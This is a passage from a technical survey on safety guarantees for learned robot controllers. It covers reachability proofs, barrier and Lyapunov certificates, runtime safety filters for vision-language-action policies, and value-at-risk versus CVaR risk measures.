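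In one test they compared this with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The region the tool marked unsafe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The rover would be safe throughout the extra area, but a set-based proof would fail there. They also tried random sampling on the original planning controller, with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid point. It missed many states from which a collision was possible, because the worst case needs a particular sequence of sensing errors that random sampling seldom produces.

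The computation this approach requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the grid has an axis for each one. With 100 points along each axis, a grid over the rover's two position coordinates and heading has a million points. A grid for a drone with 12 state variables would have 10²⁴.

### Certificates

A *certificate function* replaces the calculation of future states with a condition on a single step. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. A system with one must settle towards the target. A *barrier function* B is negative or zero on a set of safe states, and the system can never move from there to a state where B is positive. In the corridor, B(y) = |y| − 0.5 is a barrier function if ε ≤ 0.15, which restates the invariance proof. V(y) = y² is a Lyapunov function for a perfect copy with no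 pushes, since V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With pushes of 0.1 m, V is certain to fall only when the robot is more than 0.2 m from the centre.

A certificate gives a guarantee without a time limit, whereas a reachability calculation usually covers a fixed number of steps. But certificates are hard to find. Many researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, penalising it wherever the condition fails on sampled states. Manganaris and colleagues warn that the trained network may not be a certificate, because the condition can fail between samples or because no network of the chosen form satisfies it. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN therefore has to check the condition over the entire region. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer can add that state to the training data and retrain. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network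 Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller and its certificate together, partly because exact checks scale badly to large state spaces and deep networks.

### Building the proof into the training

Most of these methods try to verify a finished policy. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) instead make the certificate part of imitation training. They believed they were the first to try to ensure stability when a deep network learns by imitation.

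The method assumes a linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu, and a safe set with flat sides that is symmetric about the target, the zero state. It sets all the network's bias terms to zero so that the policy applies zero control at the target.

The neurons are then the only nonlinear parts of the closed loop. Yin and colleagues bound each one with a *sector*, a pair of straight lines through the origin that enclose the neuron's curve. For example, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v for any input v. If the input is at most 0.5 in size, a narrower sector is possible, with tanh(v) between 0.92v and v.

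The corridor example shows why the narrower sector matters. Suppose the policy is u = −0.5 · tanh(y) and there are no pushes. The wide sector implies only that y' lies between 0.5y and y, which doesn't prove that the robot gets any closer to the centre. The narrow sector puts y' between 0.5y and 0.54y, which proves that the robot gets closer. The method finds the input limits for every neuron by starting with the safe set and propagating intervals through the layers.

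For the certificate, Yin and colleagues use V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that the computer has to find. If neuron i has input v_i and output φ_i, and its sector has slopes α_i and β_i, the product (φ_i − α_i·v_i)(β_i·v_i − φ_i) is never negative. Let s be the sum of these products, each multiplied by a weight λ_i ≥ 0. The main condition is

V(x') − V(x) + s < 0.

Since s is never negative, V must fall at every step. The left side is a quadratic expression in the state and the neurons' outputs, so the condition becomes a matrix inequality, and standard software can search for a P and a set of weights that satisfy it. Another inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the safe set. Any run that starts in the ellipsoid then stays in it, never breaks the constraint, and converges to the target. The ellipsoid is therefore a certified part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting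 states from which runs converge to the target.

During training, the network's weights change too, which makes the search much harder. Yin and colleagues change variables to make the condition tractable again, then minimise

η₁ · (imitation error) − η₂ · log det(P⁻¹).

A larger determinant means a larger ellipsoid, so η₁ and η₂ control the trade-off between imitating the expert accurately and certifying a large region. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the network by gradient descent and adjusting the certificate, with a growing penalty for any mismatch between the two.

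They tried it on three simulated systems, always with two layers of tanh neurons:

- An inverted pendulum has two state variables, and the network had 10 neurons per layer. The expert was a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead. The certified ellipse fitted tightly inside the safe set.
- A model of a small-scale airliner's pitching motion also has two state variables, and the network had 16 neurons per layer. For both settings of η₂ that they tried, the certified region was larger than the expert's own. Raising η₂ from 5 to 20 enlarged it further but made the copy less accurate.
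- A car's sideways motion has four state variables, and the network had 10 neurons per layer. Raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased the determinant from 543 to 663, which makes the ellipsoid about 10% larger by volume. The car's behaviour again moved further from the expert's.

In the airliner result, the learned policy had a better guarantee than the expert it copied. When an expert is only moderately stable, a policy that deliberately departs from the expert's behavior can be more stable than an accurate copy, which inherits the expert's moderate stability.

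Strictly speaking, the certificates in these experiments apply to slightly different controllers from the ones the researchers trained. The theory requires the network and the certificate to match exactly, but the researchers stopped the algorithm after 16 to 20 rounds, with a remaining mismatch of 0.17 for the pendulum and 0.14 and 0.08 for the car. Solving the matrix inequality again with the weights frozen, a much easier problem, would show whether the trained controllers can be certified, but the published results don't mention such a check.

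Network size is a harder limit to overcome. The number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and the solving time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the neurons multiplies the time by about 64. This is why the networks in these examples have only 20 to 32 neurons.

### Imitating with something easier to verify

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a neural network by reinforcement learning, then use it as the expert that a decision tree learns to imitate. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. They deploy only the tree, so the proof doesn't involve the network, and the tree is much easier to verify.

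The VIPER algorithm runs the current tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree visited, adds these actions to the training data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The tree can then be smaller because it doesn't have to match the network where mistakes matter little. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a version without this weighting. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

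The proof used a simplified Pong with one paddle because the real game's dynamics weren't available. The goal was to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the player never loses. Each leaf of the decision tree gives one fixed action, so the whole run can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The Z3 solver then searches for a run that satisfies these inequalities and in which the player loses. If no such run exists, the policy is correct.

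The 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a losing run. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed the fault in two separate ways, by adding a node to the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer, and proved in just under five seconds that each corrected system never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, so the imitation had introduced it, but they couldn't tell whether the network had others.

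*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) automates this kind of repair for controllers that are exactly equivalent to a Boolean circuit. It derives the necessary changes from a failed reachability analysis and applies them as local patches to the circuit.

Bastani and colleagues' other proofs are narrower than their headline results suggest. On cart-pole, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree never drops the pole. But the proof covers only ten time steps, compared with 200 in a full test run, and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In a related task, the cart had to keep the pole up without travelling to the right. When they tried to prove stability there, they found that neither the tree nor the network was stable, although the tree had a perfect score, and they had to train a new tree from a different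 expert.

Trees also need a state made of a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since a model of the dynamics has to use such numbers anyway. This requirement rules out policies that work directly from camera images. A tree that copies a complicated policy can also become very large. Their controller for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, and they offered no proof for it.

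### How far proofs reach in 2026

A yearly competition supplies benchmark problems for verifying neural controllers. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, on the 12 instances from 2025. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses straight-line bounds and splitting, but it can also split the states in the middle of a run, and it keeps track of how later states depend on earlier ones. These are some of the instances whose safety or goal requirements hold:

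| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Network | CLIPPER's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 0.5 s |
| Spacecraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3 layers of 64 | 3.5 s |
| Car parking at a target | 4 | 50 | 1 layer of 500 | 79 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 2 layers of 64 | 865 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 layers of 64 | 106 s |
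| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 layers of 256 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 layers of 64 | inconclusive |

CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances whose requirements are true. The requirements in the other four are false, so CLIPPER could only compute the reachable states. Akinwande and colleagues count those four as solved too, which gives 10 of 12. CLIPPER did not solve the quadrotor or docking problem, and neither did any of the five rival tools.

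Verification tools have still improved quickly. On the car problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while an older tool of the same family took 16,348 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The rival tool CORA took 13 seconds, probably because it encloses sets in shapes that can rotate, while CLIPPER uses axis-aligned boxes. A network's training can affect verification time as much as its size does. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the one trained to resist small changes in its input took an eighth of the time to verify.

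A network of a hundred neurons is still very small by the standards of robot learning. In Lin and colleagues' main rover experiment, which had only three state variables, bounding the network's outputs across the grid took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. Manganaris and colleagues found that set-propagation tools had succeeded mostly in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and that many verifiers handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks.

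They describe transformers and diffusion policies, the architectures behind most current robot policies, as often opaque to these tools, and say that work on verifying them has only begun. These networks can be written in the form the tools require, and Li and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN accepts a transformer as readily as any other chain of operations. The obstacle is that the bounds get looser with every layer, and a diffusion policy runs its network many times for a single decision.

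*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) establishes an invariant operating region for a transformer that controls systems described by a few state variables. However, its most important guarantees are statistical, based on validation runs on 28 benchmark systems, and it leaves noise, modelling errors and partial observation to future work. For a vision-language-action model, a proof about the closed loop would also need a model of the camera's images in every reachable state, and none of the systems described here comes close to meeting that requirement.

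### A proof about a model

The main objection to formal safety is that the proof covers a model of the plant and its sensors rather than the real robot. The examples above support this objection. Yin and colleagues' method doesn't account for uncertainty about the plant. Their pendulum may swing up to 2.5 radians (143°) from upright, which is nearly upside down. At that angle, the linear model overstates gravity's turning effect about fourfold, so a certificate that extends that far doesn't prove that a real pendulum is safe. Most of the 12 competition problems allow no disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues also convert continuous motion into steps of between 0.05 and 1 second, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

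Sensors cause the same problem. Lin and colleagues verified a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using a network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of its errors on simulated test images. The proof doesn't cover larger errors, which might be much more common on a real runway at dusk.

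The usual reply is that every method makes assumptions, and a proof at least states them so people can test them. In the corridor, a building manager can log the robot's position and steering, and calculate w = y' − y − u after each step. A single value above 0.1 shows that the proof's assumption doesn't hold on that floor. Logging could never confirm the assumption with certainty, but it would have revealed the problem the first time the robot slid on the mopped floor.

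An explicit assumption can also be relaxed. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, restrict imitation to linear policies that stay stable even if the model is wrong by a stated amount. They represent the model error as an unknown system that feeds back into the plant, and require stability for every such system that amplifies its input by at most 1/γ. The engineer chooses γ and can compare this limit with errors measured on the real machine. A smaller γ allows for larger model errors, but the policy may then have to depart from the expert's behavior if the expert wasn't that robust. For linear policies, the basic stability condition is exact, so it doesn't exclude any policy that is stable on the model.

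Lin and colleagues used their sensor limits similarly. Their original controller failed when they widened the limits to cover 99.7% of the test errors, and the analysis produced worst-case runs in which the aircraft left the runway. They then searched over the controller's two settings and found values that passed.

The reply is persuasive when the assumption is about something measurable, such as a push, a braking distance or an error in estimated position. It is weaker for a policy that turns images directly into actions, because such a policy produces no estimate of the robot's position to compare with the true one.

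## Can a safety filter supply the guarantee?

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. At every step it checks the action that the policy proposes, and if that action would lead towards a violation, it substitutes one that wouldn't. The proof has to cover only the filter and the machine, not the policy, so it gets no harder as the policy network grows. This makes filters attractive for VLA models, which current verifiers are far from able to handle. But the filter needs the positions of the robot and the obstacles.

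### The nearest allowed action

Many filters rely on a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. (It is the barrier function B from the corridor proof with the sign reversed.) Suppose the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The filter allows an action only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at h = 0 the margin can't shrink any further. A robot that starts safe and obeys the condition at every moment therefore stays safe. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one action that meets the condition.

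If the policy proposes u_policy, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side of the constraint is ḣ written out. It is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in a few milliseconds.

In the corridor, h(y) = 0.5 − |y| is the distance to the nearest wall. The robot moves in steps, so the condition becomes h(y') ≥ (1 − γ)·h(y) for every push of up to 0.1 m. With γ = 0.5, the robot can use up at most half its remaining margin in one step. If the robot is at y = 0.4 m, with a margin of 0.1 m, and the policy proposes u = +0.1, towards the wall, the worst push would take it to 0.6 m. To keep a margin of 0.05 m, the filter must ensure that 0.4 + u + 0.1 ≤ 0.45, so u can be at most −0.05. It therefore replaces +0.1 with −0.05, and the worst push then takes the robot to 0.45 m. The filter would have left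 the expert's action of −0.2 unchanged.

The filter can do this only if it has a reliable measurement of y. If the policy steered wrongly because its camera lost the centre line, a filter that uses the same camera may make the same mistake.

### Which states can still be saved

Distance to an obstacle often isn't a valid control barrier function, because the machine may be unable to stop in time. The car that brakes at 5 m/s², for example, can't avoid the tree if it is travelling at 10 m/s from 7 m away. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a valid function, h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. An engineer can find this function by hand for a car that travels in a straight line, but most machines are more complicated.

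*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe set instead. Let ℓ(x) be any measure of the present margin, such as distance to the tree. The computer looks for a function V that satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) },

where f(x, u, w) is the next state. V(x) is the worst-case margin over the rest of the run, as in Lin and colleagues' analysis, except that the controller is now free to choose the best action at every step. Where V is negative, no policy can guarantee safety. For example, if the corridor robot could steer by at most 0.08 m per step, pushes of 0.1 m could carry it outwards by 2 cm at every step, and V would be negative everywhere. No filter could make that robot safe.

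A common Hamilton-Jacobi filter uses the policy's action until V is close to zero, then switches to the safest action. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) computed V for a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables in 17 seconds, on a grid of about a million points. For a quadrotor model with six variables, they trained a neural network to approximate V, because grids scale badly with the number of variables.

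Both approaches need a model of the dynamics and a description of the states to avoid. A control barrier function can be quick to rebuild when an obstacle moves, while a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation usually has to start again. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the dynamics of a robot arm by treating joint velocities as the actions and assuming that the motors follow them. The main difficulty is then the shape of the surroundings. The filter builds h from depth measurements by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle surface and its second derivatives adding up to a negative number in free space. In the corridor, with that number set to −2, the solution is h(y) = 0.25 − y², which is zero at both walls and largest in the middle. On the real robot, the computer solves the equation 40 times a second.

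### Filters on vision-language-action models

Wilkinson and colleagues added their filter to π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA model, without retraining it. The filter covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles near the target or along the route, with 1,600 episodes per method. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, because the filter prevented some collisions that would have ended the task.

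Protecting the held object accounted for much of the gain, since the avoidance rate was only 76.7% without that protection. VLSA, an earlier filter that guards only the gripper end of the arm, avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes but completed more tasks. The new filter completed 52.1% of tasks without a collision, about the same as VLSA's 54.4%.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and the hazard with a sixth, and its filter is designed to keep the five away from the sixth. A vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start, and the program then tracks it through the camera images. The filter reduced the average collision rate across six simulated conditions from 65.6% to 27.3%. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs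 with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

A manipulation filter must also identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a single attention head inside π0.5 usually indicates the object the policy is moving the robot toward. Their filter uses that head at every step to identify the target and treats everything else as an obstacle. In scenes with moving obstacles, collision rates were 14 to 34% with the filter and 48.5 to 90% without one, depending on the group of tasks.

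### Where the remaining collisions come from

The theorem behind these filters guarantees that h never becomes negative, so the remaining collisions must come from broken assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues identify three causes in their simulations, where perception was noiseless. First, the sensors never detected some obstacles. Second, some held objects slipped in the gripper, so the filter was keeping the wrong volume clear of obstacles. The third cause is partly an artefact of the simulator, whose invisible collision shapes can extend beyond the visible objects. When the arm touches one of these shapes, the contact forces stop the joints from following their commanded velocities, and the arm can drift into the object itself.

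Errors in the dynamics model can cause crashes even in tasks that don't involve contact. Ciftci and colleagues put a Hamilton-Jacobi filter on a real quadrotor that had learned from five demonstrations in each of two obstacle layouts. The quadrotor had no collisions in five runs with one layout but collided in 40% of runs with another. In the filter's model, the quadrotor could change its tilt instantly, but the real one responded with a delay. In a simulation without the delay, the filter kept the quadrotor safe.

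They also tested a filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. When given the true position, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway. When given a position estimated from camera images, it intervened too little and too late, and the aircraft left the runway only slightly less often than without a filter, even after the estimator had trained on 10,000 extra images.

The guarantee can also fail between time steps, because the condition on ḣ has to hold continuously and a computer checks it only at intervals. With α = 10 per second and a margin of 0.1 m, a robot may approach a wall at 1 m/s. If the computer checks again after 0.05 s, the robot has travelled 5 cm and has 5 cm left. If it checks after 0.25 s, the robot has travelled 25 cm, which is 15 cm too far.

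There may also be no allowed action. The theorem rules this out, but an obstacle that moves quickly or appears suddenly can still cause it. Park and colleagues' filter then makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original action, so it offers no protection when the robot is in the most danger.

Agarwal tried to measure how much each source of error matters, using a test in which the hazard moves 300 mm away. The complete system had collisions in 22.4% of episodes. Giving the filter the hazard's true motion reduced this to 20.2%, and adding its exact shape reduced it to 18.4%. On this test, better perception would therefore remove less than a fifth of the collisions. The rest could come from the time steps, infeasible corrections, an approximate model of how the arm's links move, or the elbow and upper arm, which the filter doesn't guard. The experiment doesn't separate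 these causes. The count is strict, since moving the hazard by 1 mm counts as a collision even if the robot never touches it. When only recorded contacts between robot and hazard are counted, the average rate over all six conditions was 13.2% with the filter and 53.9% without it.

### Harm that isn't a shape

These geometric filters prevent collisions, but they don't predict how hard the robot will press on something or whether a carried cup will tilt. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter that predicts both by running each proposed plan forward in an exact copy of the simulator. It checks the result against rules that limit contact force, tilt, self-collision and how far other objects move. If the policy's first plan would break a rule, the filter simulates 15 alternatives sampled from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If every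 plan is unsafe, it also adds lifting the gripper as an option.

On LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Even perfect prediction did not bring it to 100%, partly because the policy often generated no safe plan. On another task set, LIBERO-Spatial, when the first plan was unsafe, none of 64 sampled plans was safe in 43% of cases. The filter is also too slow to use on a robot. It took 5 to 8 seconds to deal with an unsafe plan, and that plan covered only a quarter of a second of motion before the next decision.

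A real robot has no exact copy of the world, and small errors in the copy can greatly reduce the safety gain. On LIBERO-Spatial, a median error of 3.18 mm in object positions removed 70% of it. Learned predictors did badly because, although they could recognise a dangerous situation, they ranked 16 plans for the same situation little better than chance. A filter has to rank plans because recognising danger isn't enough to get the robot out of it.

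Other researchers learn the Hamilton-Jacobi function V itself from images. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained filters that accept constraints in words, such as "avoid the milk box". Filtering reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46% when a robot had to move a block, but only from 84% to 72% when it had to wipe a table. Giving the filter exact object positions instead of images left the block-moving rate at 46% and reduced the wiping rate to 48%, so poor vision can't explain all the remaining collisions. The learned V, or the actions chosen with it, must also be wrong fairly often. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter provides no guarantees.

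### What filtering costs

The table compares each policy with and without its filter. The tests differ too much for a ranking of the filters.

| Filter and test | Unsafe episodes: without → with | Task success: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, static obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, six hazard conditions | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, mean of four task groups | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
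| Bolla, LIBERO-10 with an exact simulator | 29.5% → 6.0% | 88.0% → 83.0% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, moving a block, from images | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping a table, from images | 84% → 72% | 62% → 6% |

Most of the filters reduce task success only slightly on average, but that average combines tasks that a filter saved from a collision with tasks that it stopped the robot from finishing. In the SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the target object, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these failures occurred because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch. In Agarwal's tests with static hazards, the share of episodes that were safe but unfinished rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. That increase is reasonable for a robot that can simply stop, but it would be less acceptable for a drone with a limited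 battery.

The filter hurts performance partly because it takes the robot to places that the demonstrations never covered. For example, the filter steered Ciftci and colleagues' quadrotor away from the first obstacles, but the policy couldn't return it to the route. The quadrotor swung across to the other side of the test area until the filter intervened again.

One remedy is to demonstrate the task in more ways. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, keep the number of demonstrations fixed but have the operator take curved paths or pass to the left or right, even when nothing is in the way. The demonstrations then cover some of the places where a filter might push the policy. On a real robot arm, this raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% for the nominal policies to as much as 90%.

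### Training with the filter in place

Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter on. In Geiger and Straehle (2022), *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, the filter is the last layer of the policy during both training and use. The policy learns to imitate human drivers from motorway recordings.

The layer divides the possible accelerations into boxes. For each box, it checks whether the car could still avoid a crash by braking hard or swerving, whatever the other drivers do within stated limits on speed and acceleration. It leaves an action in a safe box unchanged and moves an action in an unsafe box to the nearest safe box. The car stores the escape manoeuvre from its last check. If it finds no safe box at the next step, it carries out that manoeuvre, so it always has a safe option as long as the model of the other drivers is right.

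The rest of the policy is trained through this layer using *generative adversarial imitation learning*. The policy drives in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from the human's, and the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Because the safety layer is active during training, the policy can learn to avoid awkward corrections and to recover from those it can't avoid.

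Geiger and Straehle prove that training a policy with the safety layer can keep its cost closer to the expert's than adding the layer afterwards. Let ε measure how much the policy's states and actions, averaged over a run, differ from the expert's, and let c be the highest possible cost of one step. If the policy trains with the layer, its total cost over T steps differs from the expert's by at most 2εTc. If engineers add the layer only after training, ε measures the policy without the layer, and the cost difference can grow in proportion to εT².

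Their example is a driver who follows another car at a steady distance. At each step, the learned policy has a small probability δ of drifting too close, but it has learned to drop back. With δ = 0.001, it is out of position for an average of about 0.2 steps in a run of 100. If a safety layer reacts to the drift by forcing the car onto the side strip, the car stays there for the rest of the run, because no demonstration shows how to return. The expected number of stranded steps in a run of T steps is roughly δT²/2, so doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises it from about 5 to nearly 20.

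The theorem favours training with the layer a little less than it seems to. The linear bound assumes that training reaches a small ε with the layer in place, which could be harder than without it. The quadratic loss comes from an environment built so that the imitator can't get back on course after a mistake, whereas on many roads it can.

In the motorway experiment, the car crashed or left the road in 11 to 13% of runs under ordinary adversarial imitation. With a safety layer the rate was 0%, whether or not the layer was present in training. Training with the layer, rather than adding it later, brought the car at most about 3% closer to the human's path. But the comparison covered only four seconds of driving, which gives a quadratic error little time to grow. Both versions followed the human less closely than the policy without a layer. The setting was also forgiving, since the other cars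 replayed their recorded paths and the simulation removed any car that fell behind.

### Training the constraint into the network

Another option is to use a filter only during training. Ciftci and colleagues use the Hamilton-Jacobi function V to push the expert *towards* obstacles during the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how to recover. Their quadrotor had no collisions in 20 runs across four layouts, whereas with ordinary behaviour cloning it collided in 20 to 80% of runs, depending on the layout.

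Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, change the training algorithm instead. After each ordinary imitation update, they make several safety updates. In each safety update, the filter finds the safe action nearest to the network's current choice, and the update moves the network towards it. The number of safety updates grows slowly, up to eight in their experiments. The usual alternative, adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, requires choosing how heavily to weight the penalty against imitation.

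They tested this on a simulated racing car. Behaviour cloning broke the track or heading limits in 15.3% of episodes and the new method in 1.0%, with almost identical lap times of about 5.14 seconds. The best weighted penalty still led to violations in 5.8% of episodes. Cloning an expert whose actions the filter had already corrected led to violations in 6.7%, so safe demonstrations alone didn't produce a safe policy.

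The method comes with a theorem that the network's actions on the training states become safe in the limit if each safety update moves its actions mostly in the direction of the corrections. Cao and Borrelli report that this condition fails in racing. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety updates. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, 88 to 95% of the resulting change affected actions that needed no correction.

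They attribute the improvement to the training data. The car collects new states as it learns, and the expert supplies the right action for each. Safety updates early in training change where the car goes, and therefore the data it learns from. To check this, they trained new policies by plain behaviour cloning on the final data from each kind of run. Policies trained on data from a run with safety updates had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for policies trained on data from a run without them.

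Even where the theorem applies, it covers the training states, not every state the car might reach. Cao and Borrelli therefore call a run-time filter "a sensible fallback". Their racing expert broke the limits in 31 of 120 episodes without the filter and in none with it. Its laps took about 0.05 seconds longer with the filter.

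## What does a value-at-risk bound promise?

A value-at-risk bound allows some violations, unlike proofs and safety filters, which are meant to prevent all of them. Its guarantee depends on where its probability distribution over outcomes comes from.

### One hundred runs

Suppose a robot makes 100 runs. Its loss is 0 in 90 runs, 10 in six runs (a scratched wall, say) and 100 in the other four (a broken arm). The mean loss is (6 × 10 + 4 × 100)/100 = 4.6.

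The 95% VaR is 10, the 95th loss when the losses are sorted from smallest to largest. The 95% CVaR is the average of the worst five. Four of those are 100 and one is 10, so the CVaR is 410/5 = 82.

If each broken arm cost 1,000,000 instead of 100, the CVaR would rise to 800,002, but the VaR would still be 10 because it doesn't depend on the costs beyond the 95th run. The VaR is also sensitive to the choice of level. In the original example it is 10 at 96% and 100 at 97%, so an engineer could make the system look safer by choosing the lower level.

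CVaR also has a formula that a computer can minimise:

CVaR_α(L) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(L − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

In the example, the best ν is 10. Four runs exceed it by 90 each, so the average excess over all 100 runs is 3.6, which gives 10 + 3.6/0.05 = 82. A common shortcut is to average every loss at or above the VaR. That works for smooth distributions, but here it would include all six scratched walls and give 46.

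For a harm that either happens or doesn't, CVaR tells the owner little beyond the probability of harm. The corridor policy that hits a wall once in 1,000 runs has a 95% VaR of zero and a 95% CVaR of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, which is its collision rate multiplied by 20. The owner could set a limit on the collision rate instead. CVaR is more useful when some failures are much worse than others.

### Coherent risk measures

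Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should not use VaR at all. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and they ask what a sensible rule for setting the deposit would look like. Four requirements come from finance, where a measure that meets them is called *coherent*:

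- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

CVaR, the mean and the worst case meet all four rules, but VaR breaks the rule about two robots. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of costing 100. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, so neither needs a deposit. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. An owner could therefore avoid the deposit by certifying the robots one at a time. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair.

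A robot that minimises VaR can also make terrible choices. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, two controllers face three possible disturbances, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller incurs costs of 1, 2 and 3 under these disturbances, and the second incurs 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At the 70% level, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. Another popular measure, the mean plus the variance, can favour costs that are never lower and sometimes higher, because they vary less. It gives equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 a score of 3.75, and costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 a score of 3.44, so a robot that minimises it prefers the second set.

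Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. A coherent measure such as CVaR equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions, so it gives a little protection if the assumed probabilities are wrong.

A robot that acts in stages can contradict itself even with a coherent risk measure such as CVaR. Suppose it accepts a plan if the average cost over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is at most zero, where negative costs are gains. A coin toss sends it down route A, where the cost is equally likely to be 10, −10 or −10, or down route B, where the cost is always 0. Once it is on either route, the worst two-thirds of outcomes average zero, so it accepts the plan. Before the toss, the worst four of the six equally likely outcomes are 10, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5, so it rejects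 a plan that it would accept whichever way the coin landed. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working back from the end. This removes the contradiction, but they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

They also doubt whether the rule about two robots makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on a target as separate jobs, so there are no separate deposits to compare. Their framework assumes that every cost is in money, so somebody must put a price on an injury before CVaR can average it with a scratched wall.

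### Chance in the environment

A policy's loss may be uncertain because the world is random or because the demonstrator's preferences are unknown to the robot. A value-at-risk bound needs a different distribution for each kind of uncertainty.

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) studied the first problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method used to train the motorway policy with a safety layer. They plotted the costs of 250 runs each by experts and imitators on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The imitators' costs had heavier tails, so very bad runs were more common.

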